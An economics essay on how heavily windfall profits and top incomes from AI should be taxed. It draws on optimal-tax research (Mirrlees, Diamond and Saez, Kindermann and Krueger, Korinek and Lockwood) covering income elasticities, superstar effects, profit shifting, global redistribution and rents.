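AI could make workers more equal in productivity while making top incomes less equal. The best evidence for the first effect comes from people who use AI tools in ordinary jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

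If this pattern were common, the spread of skills among workers would shrink, which would weaken the case for high marginal rates on middle incomes. But the assistant ran on an early language model, and the agents stayed in charge of the conversation. Systems that handle customers on their own might affect workers very differently.

Studies of this kind also leave out people who never get the job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers. Pay had changed much less. AI could therefore compress wages within a job while increasing inequality between people who have such jobs and people who don't.

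At the other end of the distribution, AI companies have competed for a small number of researchers with very large offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers go to too few people to have a noticeable effect on the median wage, but they can affect a, which depends on the average income above a threshold.

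Suppose 1,000 people earn more than $1 million and their average income is $3 million, which makes *a* equal to 1.5. Ten of them then become AI founders or star researchers and make $500 million each, while the other 990 still average $3 million. The group's average rises to almost $8 million and *a* falls to about 1.14. With an elasticity of 0.25, the optimal top rate rises only from 73 percent to 78 percent, even though the group's total income more than doubles.

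If AI multiplied all top incomes by the same factor, the parameter a would not change. It measures how unequally income is distributed among people at the top, not how much of the economy's income they receive together. A country could therefore become far more unequal without any change in the optimal top rate, although the revenue from that rate would change.

The same may be true if income shifts from workers to shareholders. In the 2013 American data that Boar and Midrigan use, the top 1 percent of earners received 22 percent of all income, and the top 1 percent by wealth held 35 percent of all wealth. The richest tenth of each group had a little under two thirds of that group's total. So if AI profits went to shareholders in proportion to their existing wealth, the share of income at the top could rise a great deal while a stayed about the same. A windfall that went mainly to the owners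 of one or two companies would be more concentrated than existing wealth.

For the rest of the tax schedule, greater inequality is a reason to redistribute more. Mankiw and colleagues calculated optimal taxes for the American wage distributions of 1979 and 2007, assuming lognormal skills in both years. Because the spread was wider in 2007, the optimal average tax rates on high earners were higher and the payments to the least skilled were larger. So even a critic who insists that skills are lognormal should accept more redistribution if AI makes workers' earning power less equal.

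### Income from ownership

If two people in the Mirrlees model work the same hours and one earns a hundred times as much, the higher earner must be a hundred times as skilled. Economists can therefore use the model to infer skills from incomes.

Inferring skill from income fails when the income comes from ownership. Two equally skilled engineers might each have a salary of $400,000, but one joined an AI company early and owns 0.1 percent of it. If the company is later worth $500 billion, that engineer can sell the shares for $500 million. Anyone who treated the whole sum as that year's earnings would conclude that this engineer was more than a thousand times as skilled as the other.

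This mistake would greatly exaggerate what the economy loses if the richer engineer works less, because an hour of that engineer's time is worth no more than an hour of the other's. But the engineer may have joined a risky company, or investors may have funded it, because its shares might become valuable. A tax on the gain could discourage those decisions even if it didn't change anyone's working hours.

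The top-rate formula can in principle handle income from any source, provided that a and e describe the same kind of income. The usual value of 1.5 for a comes from total income on American tax returns, which includes dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares. Heathcote and Tsujiyama's estimate of 2.2 is for labour income. With an elasticity of 0.25, using 2.2 instead of 1.5 would lower the best top rate from 73 percent to 65 percent. Some of the gap between the two estimates may be due to differences in method, since Heathcote and Tsujiyama fitted a curve to the whole distribution rather than only its top. In any case, leaving out most income from ownership does not bring the best top rate back down to 20 percent.

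Income may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hellwig and Werquin (2023), in *A Fair Day's Pay for a Fair Day's Work*, note that consumption is much less concentrated at the top than income, because very rich people save most of their income. In their preferred calibration, the standard method gives a top rate of 80 percent with the income distribution but only 50 percent with the consumption distribution. Models without saving can't explain this difference, because everyone in them consumes their whole after-tax income.

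Hellwig and Werquin therefore extend the model to include saving. Since the highest earners consume only a tiny share of their income, the standard formula gives the combined tax burden on their work and saving. They conclude that governments should split this burden between a top income tax of around 60 percent and a savings tax equivalent to about 35 percent of capital income, or 1.8 percent of wealth each year. Their formulas still apply when some people earn much higher returns than others, as the founders of a successful AI company would.

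## How strongly top incomes respond

With an elasticity, e, of 0.25, the top-rate formula gives optimal top rates between 57 and 78 percent. A critic of windfall clauses can accept that top incomes have a thick tail and still argue that top earners respond far more strongly than an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

The formula also shows how strong the response would have to be. If the government gives no weight to what top earners lose (g = 0), the best rate is 1/(1 + a × e). This is 50 percent when a × e is 1, and 20 percent when a × e is 4. The elasticity that justifies each rate depends on how concentrated top incomes are:

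| Pareto parameter (a) | Best top rate is 50% or less if e is at least | Best top rate is 20% or less if e is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (American labour income) | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 (all American income) | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.14 (the example with ten AI fortunes) | 0.88 | 3.51 |

Raising the top rate from 50 to 55 percent would reduce the income top earners report by about 7 percent if the elasticity is 0.67, and by about a quarter if it is 2.67.

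These thresholds apply to the combined rate of all taxes on the same dollar. If a windfall levy takes 50 cents and other taxes take 20, the combined rate is 70 percent. That is too high, even for a government that only wants revenue, if a × e exceeds 0.43, which happens when a is 1.5 and the elasticity is above 0.29. It is therefore much easier to argue that a high levy on top of existing taxes goes too far than that the best top rate is 20 percent.

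### What the elasticity includes

A surgeon who faces a higher tax rate might see fewer patients. The surgeon might also claim more deductions, set up a company to receive the fees, or move abroad, and a student who expects high taxes later might never train as a surgeon. All of these responses reduce taxable income, so e includes them.

When surgeons perform fewer operations or forgo training, the economy suffers a real loss. If they perform the same operations but bill through a company, patients lose nothing, and the main waste is the cost of accountants and lawyers. A surgeon who emigrates is a loss to one country but goes on treating patients in another.

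Governments can also influence the size of the response. Scheuer and Slemrod (2020), in *Taxation and the Superrich*, point out that these elasticities are smaller when a tax covers more kinds of income, when people cannot easily relabel what they earn, and when the authorities enforce the rules well. A high elasticity may therefore be a reason to close gaps in the tax rather than lower its rate.

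De Rosa, Leites and Rueda found both kinds of response in Uruguay, where a 2012 reform changed marginal rates for some people in the top 1 percent of labour incomes but not others. They compared the two groups using tax records and estimated an elasticity of 0.77 for reported labour income. Some people also stopped reporting labour income altogether, mostly because they shifted towards the corporate tax.

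Shifted income still brings in some revenue. With an elasticity of 0.77 and an a of 1.5, the best top rate is 46 percent if the missing income escapes tax completely. If half of it reappears in company accounts and is taxed at 25 percent there, the best rate rises to 53 percent. If that half is taxed at the same rate as wages, the government loses nothing on it and the best rate is 63 percent.

For the owners of AI companies, the bigger gap may be income that never enters the tax base. Someone whose shares rise in value by $1 billion generally pays no income tax on the gain until they sell. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. From 2018 to 2020 this group paid 24 percent of its economic income in tax, compared with 45 percent for the people with the highest labour incomes. The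 difference arose largely because little of the group's income was taxable. Raising the top rate of income tax would therefore miss much of an AI founder's gain, even if founders respond only weakly to taxes.

### Stern's correction

Mirrlees assumed how people respond to taxes rather than estimating it. His well-being function, log x + log(1 − y), sets the elasticity of substitution between consumption and leisure at 1, so when an hour of work buys 10 percent less, people shift towards leisure until their ratio of consumption to leisure is about 10 percent lower. This elasticity differs from e, which describes reported income, but a higher value of either makes taxes more harmful.

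In *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*, Stern checked this assumption against a study of 3,203 married American men whose wives did not have paid jobs. Men with 10 percent higher wages worked about 1.5 percent fewer hours. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, higher wages would not reduce hours at all, so the true figure had to be lower, and Stern calculated it to be about 0.4.

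This estimate was fairly uncertain. Other plausible values for the effect of wages on hours could put it anywhere from below 0.1 to around 0.7, and Stern noted that men with non-working wives probably respond less than most people. A study of women with working husbands found elasticities of around 0.8. Hours worked don't measure effort or enthusiasm, which taxes might also discourage.

Stern then calculated the best flat tax with the narrow spread of skills that Mirrlees had considered realistic. In the main case, the government is moderately egalitarian and spends about a fifth of what the economy produces:

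| Elasticity of substitution | Best flat rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 35% |

As the elasticity falls to zero, the best rate rises to 100 percent. At zero, people want goods and leisure in fixed proportions, so extra leisure is worthless to them without extra goods. If the government takes everything they earn and gives everyone the same income, they gain nothing by working either less or more, so the result assumes that people who are indifferent will work as much as the government wants.

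Stern also found that a tax above the best rate does more damage than one equally far below it. At an elasticity of 0.4, where the best flat rate is 54 percent, a rate of 30 percent reduces welfare by as much as a 2 percent cut in everyone's consumption would, while a rate of 80 percent does as much harm as a cut of about 5 percent. A government that is unsure how people respond should therefore set its rate somewhat below its best guess. The same may be true of windfall levies, so a levy that overshoots the best rate by ten points could do more harm than a tax system that falls ten points short.

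Stern's rates show that Mirrlees's low rates depended on assuming a strong response to taxes as well as on a thin tail of skills. They do not settle what the top rate should be, because they apply to everyone.

### Estimates for top earners

Economists usually estimate e by comparing people whose tax rates changed by different amounts. This is difficult at the top, because high incomes often rise or fall for reasons unrelated to taxes. In *Laffer Curves Are Flat*, Moore, Pecoraro and Splinter (2026) survey the American estimates. They consider Diamond and Saez's figure of 0.25 too low for top earners and treat 0.40 as a mid-range figure, which gives a best rate of 63 percent when a is 1.5. For the top 1 percent, they cite Saez's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 or higher and a long-run estimate of 0.77 by Macnamara and colleagues, the same figure as in Uruguay.

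An optimal top rate of 50 percent or less has some empirical support, since the higher estimates exceed the required elasticity of 0.67. A rate of 20 percent requires an elasticity about 3.5 times 0.77.

Dufour, Michaud and Smart, in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, examined whether people with higher incomes respond more strongly to taxes, which could justify rates that fall towards the top. They studied reforms that changed top rates by different amounts and at different thresholds, which helped them separate the effect of taxes from other changes in top incomes. People with higher incomes did respond more, but apparently because they noticed the reforms more. A higher top rate takes very little from someone just above the threshold and a large share of the income of someone far above it. The government loses the revenue whatever the reason for the response, but a response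 that depends on how noticeable a reform is may not carry over to a different tax.

Moore and colleagues, who work for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, also built their own model of the American economy, which includes many ways to avoid the top rate, such as turning a business into a corporation or giving more to charity. When they count all federal taxes, revenue peaks at a top federal income tax rate of 40 percent. That is only three points above the present rate, and the increase would raise about 0.1 percent of GDP. Americans at the top already face a combined marginal rate of roughly 50 percent, so this result is far from supporting a top rate of 20 percent. But it suggests that higher income tax rates at the top would not pay for large dividends to the public.

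### Skills and luck over a lifetime

Most tax reforms are too recent or too short-lived to show how taxes affect decisions whose benefits come decades later. *Taxing Top Earners* (Badel, Huggett and Luo, 2017) models people who spend time learning when they are young and earn more later. In the model, a high top rate reduces what they keep of those later earnings but not the time that learning takes, so future top earners learn less.

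This also reduces revenue from other sources. People who expect to reach the top earn less on the way up, and pay less tax while they are still below the threshold. Once they are at the top, they have less to spend and less income from savings, which the government also taxes. Badel and colleagues therefore use a formula with three elasticities:

t = (1 − a₂e₂ − a₃e₃) / (1 + a₁e₁).

The first product, a₁e₁, is the familiar response of top incomes. The second covers taxes from people below the threshold, and the third covers other taxes that top earners pay. In the model, the three products are about 0.54, 0.18 and 0.09. Revenue peaks at a top rate of 49 percent, or 59 percent if skills do not respond to taxes. In both versions, much of the fall from 73 percent comes from the second and third products.

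*High Marginal Tax Rates on the Top 1 Percent?* (Kindermann and Krueger, 2022) also models whole lifetimes but finds a best top rate of 79 percent, with revenue peaking at 87 percent. In its model, people have a small chance of becoming extremely productive for a while, and taxes do not affect that chance. Nobody can buy insurance against missing out, so a high top rate that pays for lower taxes on everyone else substitutes for it.

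The stars in this model keep working despite the tax, because they want to save while their luck lasts and the tax leaves them with less to save. Output still falls by about 4 percent at first, and total consumption eventually falls by about 6 percent. But the loss falls on people who reach the very top, and average consumption among everyone else rises.

The result depends on how much people value insurance and on how long stars stay at the top. If people have logarithmic utility, which makes them less averse to risk, the best rate is 64 percent. Without superstar incomes, it drops below 40 percent. It is also much lower if stars stay stars for life, because people already at the top lose a great deal and no longer need insurance against falling back. Later generations still benefit about as much as they would if stars could fall back, since nobody knows in advance which of them will become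 stars.

Kindermann and Krueger think their model suits entertainers, athletes and some entrepreneurs better than professionals who reach the top through long training. AI companies have both. A researcher who spent ten years learning the field resembles the top earners in Badel and colleagues' model, while an early employee whose company happened to beat its rivals looks more like the temporarily high earners in Kindermann and Krueger's. The insurance argument is also stronger if a country adopts the levy before anyone knows which companies will win.

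### Superstars

Small differences in skill can lead to enormous differences in pay when the best people get the best jobs. A company might put a slightly better AI researcher in charge of its largest cluster of chips, where a small improvement is worth far more than it would be elsewhere. Such people may seem like obvious candidates for higher taxes, since their pay exaggerates their skill.

*The Taxation of Superstars* (Scheuer and Werning, 2016) shows that a tax that discourages effort can reduce top incomes more than one would expect from studying ordinary workers, or people who have not had time to change jobs. A superstar who puts in more effort does better work and also gets a better job, so 1 percent more effort can raise pay by much more than 1 percent.

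Scheuer and Werning calculate that if the estimate of 0.25 leaves out superstar effects, the true elasticity is 0.4 and the optimal top rate is 62 percent instead of 73 percent. For chief executives, whose pay has a Pareto parameter of about 3, the rate falls from 57 percent to 25 percent, or to 45 percent if superstar effects are half as strong. The 25 percent rate is close to Mirrlees's low rates even though executive pay has a Pareto tail.

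The correction does not apply to every estimate. Scheuer and Werning note that a study already captures the effect if the superstars it observes face a lasting tax change of their own and have time to change jobs. Some of the higher estimates for top earners may already include part of this effect, so raising them could count the same response twice.

Scheuer and Werning also consider new technology that creates superstars. Top incomes become more concentrated, which lowers a and favours a higher tax rate, but e rises as well. If people's willingness to make an effort has not changed, the two effects cancel and the best top rate stays the same. In the example of ten AI fortunes, the best rate rose from 73 to 78 percent. But if superstar effects produced those fortunes, e might have risen from 0.25 to about 0.33, and the best rate would still be 73 percent.

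This work is hard to use against a levy on AI profits, however, because Scheuer and Werning study the tax on earnings, and their basic model assumes that the government takes 100 percent of company profits. In versions where high profit taxes would discourage people from starting or running firms, the best profit tax is below 100 percent, but the government still chooses it separately from the tax on earnings.

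### Researchers, models and data centres that can move

A country loses much more tax revenue when a top earner leaves than when one works a little less. Take a researcher who earns $5 million and pays 45 percent of it in tax. If the researcher earns 2 percent less, the government loses about $45,000, but if the researcher emigrates, it loses $2.25 million. The decision to leave depends on the whole tax bill, and therefore on the average tax rate.

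Estimates of this response vary widely. Moore and colleagues cite research on moves between American states, which lower the estimated revenue-maximising top rate by 5 percentage points in one study and by roughly 50 in another. A 50-point reduction would take a 73 percent rate down to the low twenties. But moving to another state is much easier than leaving the country, and people who change states still pay federal taxes. The larger estimate is therefore mainly a reason for individual states to be cautious about taxing AI researchers heavily.

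Companies can move their profits without moving people. Engineers in California might design a model that trains in Texas and runs on servers in Norway for customers in Brazil. Kasy (2025), in *Taxation and AI*, points out that it is unclear where production happens in such cases, and that companies can set fictitious prices for data and algorithms to shift profits to low-tax countries. For example, a company could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a tax haven, then pay that subsidiary $8 billion a year to use it. If the company would otherwise have made a $10 billion profit at home, only $2 billion remains there. Tax authorities are supposed to check such payments against what unrelated companies would charge each other, but few companies sell the rights to a leading AI model, so there may be no comparable price.

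Data centres are harder to move once they are built, so companies might respond little to a new tax on them at first. If companies build their next data centres in another country, a study that covered only the first year or two would underestimate the long-run elasticity.

International coordination lowers the elasticity because it leaves fewer lower-tax countries to move income to. Suppose e is 0.6 for a single country, and 0.35 of that comes from income moving abroad. With a at 1.5, the best top rate for a country acting alone is 53 percent. If every country charged the same rate, moving would save no tax, so e would fall to 0.25 and the best rate would rise to 73 percent.

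Partial coordination also helps. Moving a dollar of profit from a country that taxes it at 50 percent to one that doesn't tax it saves 50 cents, but with a worldwide minimum of 15 percent it saves only 35. Kasy describes the global tax agreement of 2021 as a sensible partial solution, because it combines a minimum tax on corporate profits with some taxation in the countries where companies make their sales. Taxing profits where sales are made helps because a company can easily move the rights to a model to another country, but not its customers. By April 2025, however, the United States was threatening to retaliate against countries that complied. This is especially a problem for taxes on AI because many of the leading companies are American.

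If a windfall clause counts a company's worldwide profits, the company could not avoid it by shifting profits between subsidiaries. But researchers and investors could still leave for a company that never signed the clause.

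## Whose welfare the calculation counts

Most of the top rates calculated so far use a welfare weight, g, of zero, which means the government ignores what top earners lose. A utilitarian calculation, which counts everyone's welfare equally, gives almost the same rates.

### What a rich person's dollar is worth

If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar is worth 1/c to someone who consumes c. Suppose half of a country's people consume $20,000 a year and the other half $80,000. If the government shares out its revenue equally, an extra dollar of revenue adds an average of (1/20,000 + 1/80,000)/2, or 1/32,000, to well-being. An extra dollar adds 1/50,000,000 for an AI founder who consumes $50 million, so g, the founder's gain relative to that average, is about 0.0006. It would be 0.001 if everyone else consumed the average of $50,000, and inequality among them lowers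 it.

The table treats g as one divided by the top earners' consumption relative to the average. It uses a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25:

| Top earners' consumption | g | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the average | 0.5 | 57% |
| 10 times the average | 0.1 | 71% |
| 100 times the average | 0.01 | 73% |
| 1,000 times the average | 0.001 | 73% |

Because the very rich save so much, a founder might earn 10,000 times the average and consume only 100 times the average, but this makes almost no difference to the best tax rate. The choice of a logarithm also matters little. If the value of a dollar fell only with the square root of consumption, g would be about 0.03 at a thousand times average consumption, and the best rate would be 72 percent.

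With these values of a and e, a top rate of 20 percent requires a g of 0.91, which fits someone who consumes about 10 percent more than the average. So a utilitarian who wants low rates on AI fortunes has to argue from behaviour or from the shape of the tail, because concern for the rich can't justify them. That concern could partly justify low rates in Mirrlees's table, since the best-paid people there earned only about three times the median.

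Allègre thinks economists abandon utilitarian logic when they choose the top rate that raises the most revenue. This criticism seems a little unfair, because utilitarian logic itself makes the weight on the founder's welfare negligible.

A levy on companies is less clear-cut because some shareholders are ordinary people with pensions. If a fifth of the burden fell on people with average consumption and the rest on the very rich, g would be about 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, the best rate would be 68 percent.

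### Counting the whole world

In Mirrlees's model, the government taxes and helps the people of one country, while a windfall clause is meant to benefit people everywhere. Utilitarians have no reason to count only one country's people. A critic who uses a national calculation to reject a global clause is counting a different population from the one the clause is meant to benefit.

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki treated the world as a single optimal tax problem in *Why World Redistribution Fails* (2002), which they published in 2005 as *The limitations of decentralized world redistribution*. Their model covers 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's people. In one version, each country chooses its own best flat tax and divides the proceeds equally among its residents. In the other, a single flat tax applies worldwide and pays for an equal grant to everyone.

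| | Separate national taxes | One world tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 41% on average | 62% |
| Gini coefficient of consumption (0 is complete equality) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Consumption of the median person in the world, adjusted for prices | $1,599 | $6,198 |
| Average consumption in the United States | $29,058 | $15,072 |
| Share of available time that people work | 21% | 9% |
| Share of people who do not work | 2% | 15% |

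National taxes hardly affect world inequality because most of it is between countries, and no country contains both the world's richest and its poorest people. With no taxes, the world Gini coefficient would be 0.695. Under the world tax, everyone receives $3,112 a year, more than income per head in 73 countries. To finance this, the United States sends $16,432 per resident abroad, and people in the 25 richest countries end up worse off.

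The world rate is higher because earning power varies more, which also raised rates in Mirrlees's sixth example. It depends surprisingly little on how egalitarian the planner is. With three degrees of concern for equality, Kopczuk and colleagues got world rates of 60, 62 and 64 percent. A utilitarian with logarithmic well-being falls between the first two. Kopczuk and colleagues also assumed that people respond strongly to taxes, with the same elasticity of substitution as Mirrlees. A weaker response would probably raise the rate.

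The 62 percent rate applies to everyone, however, so we can infer little from it about the rate at the top. Counting foreigners barely lowers the founder's weight, which was already close to zero, but it greatly lowers the weight of ordinary shareholders. In the simulation with national taxes, the average American consumes almost six times the world average, so a dollar to that person is worth at most 17 percent as much as a dollar shared equally among everyone in the world. If average Americans bear a fifth of the levy, g is about 0.03 instead of 0.2, and the best rate is 72 percent. The objection that many shareholders are not rich is therefore much weaker if the money goes to the whole world.

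A windfall clause would also avoid much of the harm that the world tax does in this model. Work falls mostly in poor countries, where people face a 62 percent tax and receive a grant larger than their previous income. A clause taxes nobody's wages, and its payments would be far smaller. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion. The company would owe about $488 billion, or roughly $49 for each of ten billion people.

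### Global giving or national taxation

If the United States collected that $488 billion and shared it among 350 million Americans, each would receive about $1,400, which would raise an annual income of $50,000 by 2.8 percent. The global payment of $49 would raise an annual income of $1,000 by 4.9 percent. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a billion people at that level would together gain about five times as much well-being as all the Americans, while receiving only a tenth of the money.

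O'Keefe and colleagues prefer global giving to national taxation mainly because of who would benefit. They expect the companies that earn windfalls to be in countries that are already rich, and many other countries would have no way to tax the profits. Governments tend to spend tax revenue mostly on their own citizens, even when projects abroad would do more good per dollar. A charitable fund could choose the best use of the money, which may not be cash grants, since the charity evaluator GiveWell rates malaria prevention and deworming as more cost-effective. If a government would spend the money best, the fund could give it the money.

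Aid budgets support their view of governments. In 1998, American development aid came to $33 per resident, or 0.10 percent of national income. Kopczuk and colleagues calculated that, if no aid went to waste, this implied that the country valued the average foreigner 16 percent as much as an American, and an Ethiopian one two-thousandth as much. The calculation can't separate indifference from expected waste, because the Ethiopian figure would be the same if Americans valued Ethiopians equally but expected only one dollar in 2,000 to reach them.

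The figure for Ethiopia comes from their main case, where the planner is more egalitarian than a utilitarian. If well-being is logarithmic in consumption, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's consumption. In their simulation, the average American consumed about 340 times as much as the average Ethiopian. Even if 95 percent of the money were lost on the way, the rest would do about 17 times as much good in Ethiopia as the whole sum would in America. The gap has narrowed since 1999, the year of their income data, but hardly by enough to reverse the comparison.

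A government that counts only its own residents would reach the opposite conclusion. A windfall clause takes money that the government might have taxed and sends most of it abroad. If the company can deduct its payments, the treasury also loses revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues leave aside whether the payments are deductible.

They concede that redistribution by democratic institutions is often more legitimate than redistribution by others, and that companies might comply better with a tax. They think a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should supersede the clause, but a badly designed national tax should not. They suggest that an independent body could decide whether a given tax qualifies, though people would have to agree on who appoints it.

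They propose making the spending accountable through written reasons for major decisions, outside review and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries. They suggest making it legitimate by letting the public elect some of the decision-makers, giving international organisations a say, or allowing individuals to challenge the fund's management in court. But they also want companies to agree to the clause, and one way they suggest to encourage this is to give companies some influence over the spending. That conflicts directly with the other proposals, and it is close to what Larks feared when he pictured a chief executive directing half of a company's profits.

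Better spending rules also wouldn't settle who should hold power, because the clause shares out the money from advanced AI but leaves control of the technology with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues sympathise with this objection but leave the question of control for others. Someone whose main worry is private power might reasonably prefer a national tax, or public ownership with voting rights, even if the money did less good.

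Judged on welfare alone, the global clause is much better than national taxation, provided that companies sign it and pay. To prefer national taxation, one has to give legitimacy a great deal of weight or expect the fund to waste nearly all its money.

### Objections to adding up well-being

All of this assumes that a policy is better if it produces more total well-being. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) tested how far people will follow that idea. Tall men earn more, and nobody can become shorter to save tax, so in the Mirrlees model a government should use height as a clue to earning power. Mankiw and Weinzierl divided 1,738 white American men in their thirties into three groups by height. The tall group's average wage was 16 percent higher than the short group's. Under the model's optimal tax, a tall man who earns $50,000 pays about $4,500 more than a short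 man with the same income.

"The Optimal Taxation of Height" concludes that readers must either support a height tax or reject, or at least significantly amend, the standard utilitarian approach. Either choice weakens the case against windfall clauses. Critics who support the height tax accept, as Mirrlees did, that governments should look for other taxes to complement the income tax. If they reject the utilitarian approach instead, they can no longer oppose a clause merely because it lowers total welfare. But without that approach, the clause's advocates also lose their argument that a dollar does more good for a poorer person.

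The height tax treats people with equal incomes unequally, which is one reason to dislike it. A windfall clause similarly takes money from companies that sign it and nothing from equally profitable rivals that don't, but the companies that pay have agreed to do so.

Consent matters even more to libertarians. Mankiw and Weinzierl cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if it arises from just acquisition and voluntary transfer, and the economist Milton Friedman, who saw taxing some people solely to give to others as coercion. These views count against an AI-dividend tax whatever the tax rate, including 20 percent, but much less against a windfall clause, which a company adopts voluntarily. Shareholders who opposed the promise might complain, but anyone who bought shares afterwards knew about it.

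Desert-based views, which hold that people should keep what they have earned, are harder to classify. A founder may deserve a large reward for years of difficult work. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the public paid for basic research and for educating engineers, and that all of humanity bears the risks of developing AI. If that gives the public a claim to part of the profits, desert supports some sharing, and the claim based on risk extends to people in every country.

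*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) offers a way to put such views into the tax formulas. The formulas stay the same, but society directly chooses the weight on each person's extra dollar. That choice can depend on things that don't affect well-being, such as family background or whether income came from effort or luck. The approach also avoids a problem for utilitarians, whose theory recommends equalizing all after-tax incomes if nobody responds to taxes. If the weight on people rises with the tax they already pay, the best rate can be well below 100%.

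In one example, based on equality of opportunity, the government gives weight only to people from disadvantaged backgrounds, because they had to work harder for the same income. Suppose these people are half of the population but a tenth of top earners. Then g, the value the government places on an extra dollar for top earners relative to a dollar of public money, is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the optimal top rate is 68 percent with the usual parameter values. If the government cares only about people in poverty, g is zero and the rate is 73 percent. A society that thinks AI founders deserve their gains might choose a g of 0.63, which lowers the rate to 50 percent. To reach 20 percent, it would have to value a founder's extra dollar at 91 cents of public money, and few views about desert would support that if the gains owed much to luck.

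The method can evaluate small changes to an existing tax system, but it has no systematic way to compare two very different systems. This limits its use for a change as large as a 50 percent levy on windfall profits. A later critique, *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (2021), argues that the weights can serve as a "get out of jail free" card, because economists can avoid a moral question by assuming that some choice of weights will resolve it. The founder's g of 0.63 is open to this criticism because assigning that weight does not explain why founders deserve it.

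Allègre would abandon the approach as a guide to policy. He argues that a model can change people's minds only if they are surer of its assumptions than of its conclusions, and most people have firmer views about tax rates than about the right degree of concern for equality. He thinks the model has failed in its purpose of separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He cites estimates by the economist François Bourguignon in which the best guaranteed income ranges from 13 to 85 percent of average income, depending on the assumptions. He also describes how a newspaper column can present a result that holds only under narrow conditions as what "economic analysis shows".

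Anyone who opposes windfall clauses because "Mirrlees proved that top rates should be low" is making this mistake, and so are advocates who present a 73 percent rate as a finding of economics. The criticism has less force at the top of the income scale than at the bottom, because the best guaranteed income depends heavily on how much a society cares about equality, while the best top rate hardly does once g is close to zero. People with quite different values can therefore agree that they need to find out how much of an AI fortune would still be made if a levy took half of it.

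## Gains that are rents or luck

Some owners would make a fortune from AI even if they kept very little of it. Suppose a farmer's land beside a large power station is worth $2 million as farmland, but a company offers $20 million for it to build a data centre. The farmer would sell for anything above $2 million, so the other $18 million is a rent, a return above what it takes to get the farmer to sell. If the government took 90 percent of the rent, the farmer would still sell, because the sale would leave him $1.8 million ahead. The company would build the same data centre, and the public would gain $16.2 million.

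Income from rents or luck has an elasticity of zero in the top-rate formula, so the best rate is 100 percent for any welfare weight below 1. Surgeons in the Mirrlees model also earn more than it would take to get them to work at all. But an income tax can't take that surplus without also taxing their last hour of work each week, which they are barely willing to do. Mirrlees's low rates come from that problem, and a tax only on rents avoids it.

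### Taxing a fixed factor

Korinek and Lockwood add rents to a model of an economy that no longer needs labour. Production uses capital, K, which people can make more of, and a fixed factor, F, such as land, which they can't:

Y = A × K^γ × F^(1 − γ),

where Y is output and A is productivity. If γ is 0.7, owners of capital receive 70 cents of every dollar of output and owners of the fixed factor receive 30 cents. A tax on the normal return to capital discourages saving, so the economy ends up with less capital. A tax on the 30 cents changes nothing except who gets them.

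Their Proposition 5 describes the best policy in the long run. The government could come as close as it liked to equal consumption for everyone by taxing the fixed factor and people's initial capital at almost 100 percent, leaving the return on new saving untaxed, and managing public capital well. An extremely high consumption tax would do the same. Both policies are unrealistic, since a levy on initial capital looks like expropriation and people evade very high consumption taxes. If there is a ceiling on the consumption tax, the best tax on the fixed factor satisfies

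Cov(u′(c), f) = 0,

where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to a person and f is how much of the fixed factor that person owns. As long as the big owners are richer than other people, the covariance is negative, and a higher tax moves money to people who need it more without reducing output. The government should therefore keep raising the rate until ownership no longer predicts who is better off. If the big owners also hold most of the capital, that might not happen even at 100 percent.

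Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to monopoly profits and to economies that AI systems dominate. Governments could tax rents in these cases "at rates approaching 100 percent" without distorting investment, provided they can identify and isolate them, which is a demanding condition. Where a government can't tell rents from normal returns and must tax both at the same rate, the best rate is higher than it would be for capital alone, because part of the tax falls on a fixed factor, whose supply doesn't respond to the tax. The best rate rises with the fixed factor's share of income and with how unequally people own it.

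One practical approach they suggest is a windfall profits tax that applies when a company's returns exceed some threshold. The windfall clause's schedule instead depends on the size of a company's profits, regardless of how much it invested to earn them. If world product were $120 trillion, a company that invested $20 trillion and earned 8 percent, or $1.6 trillion, would owe about $91 billion even if 8 percent were no more than its investors required. A company that invested $10 billion and made $100 billion would owe nothing, though most of its profit may be rent.

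### Where the AI rents might be

The list of possible AI rents is fairly long, but each of them has a part that somebody had to create:

| Source of the gain | Why some of it may be a rent | What a heavy tax might still discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Customers pay more because they have no good alternative | Building the product in the first place |
| Scarce chips | Buyers bid up the price of a limited supply | New designs and new factories |
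| Unique data | Nobody can recreate the records | Collecting and cleaning more data |
| Land and grid access | Few sites already have a large power connection | New power lines and power stations |

When a hospital sells an AI company access to thirty years of scans, the payment is mostly a rent, because the hospital collected the scans to treat patients. If a company pays doctors to label new scans for sale, most of its revenue covers that cost. Korinek and Lockwood make a similar point about the rare earths used in computing hardware. The known deposits are fixed, but companies may find more if they expect to profit from looking.

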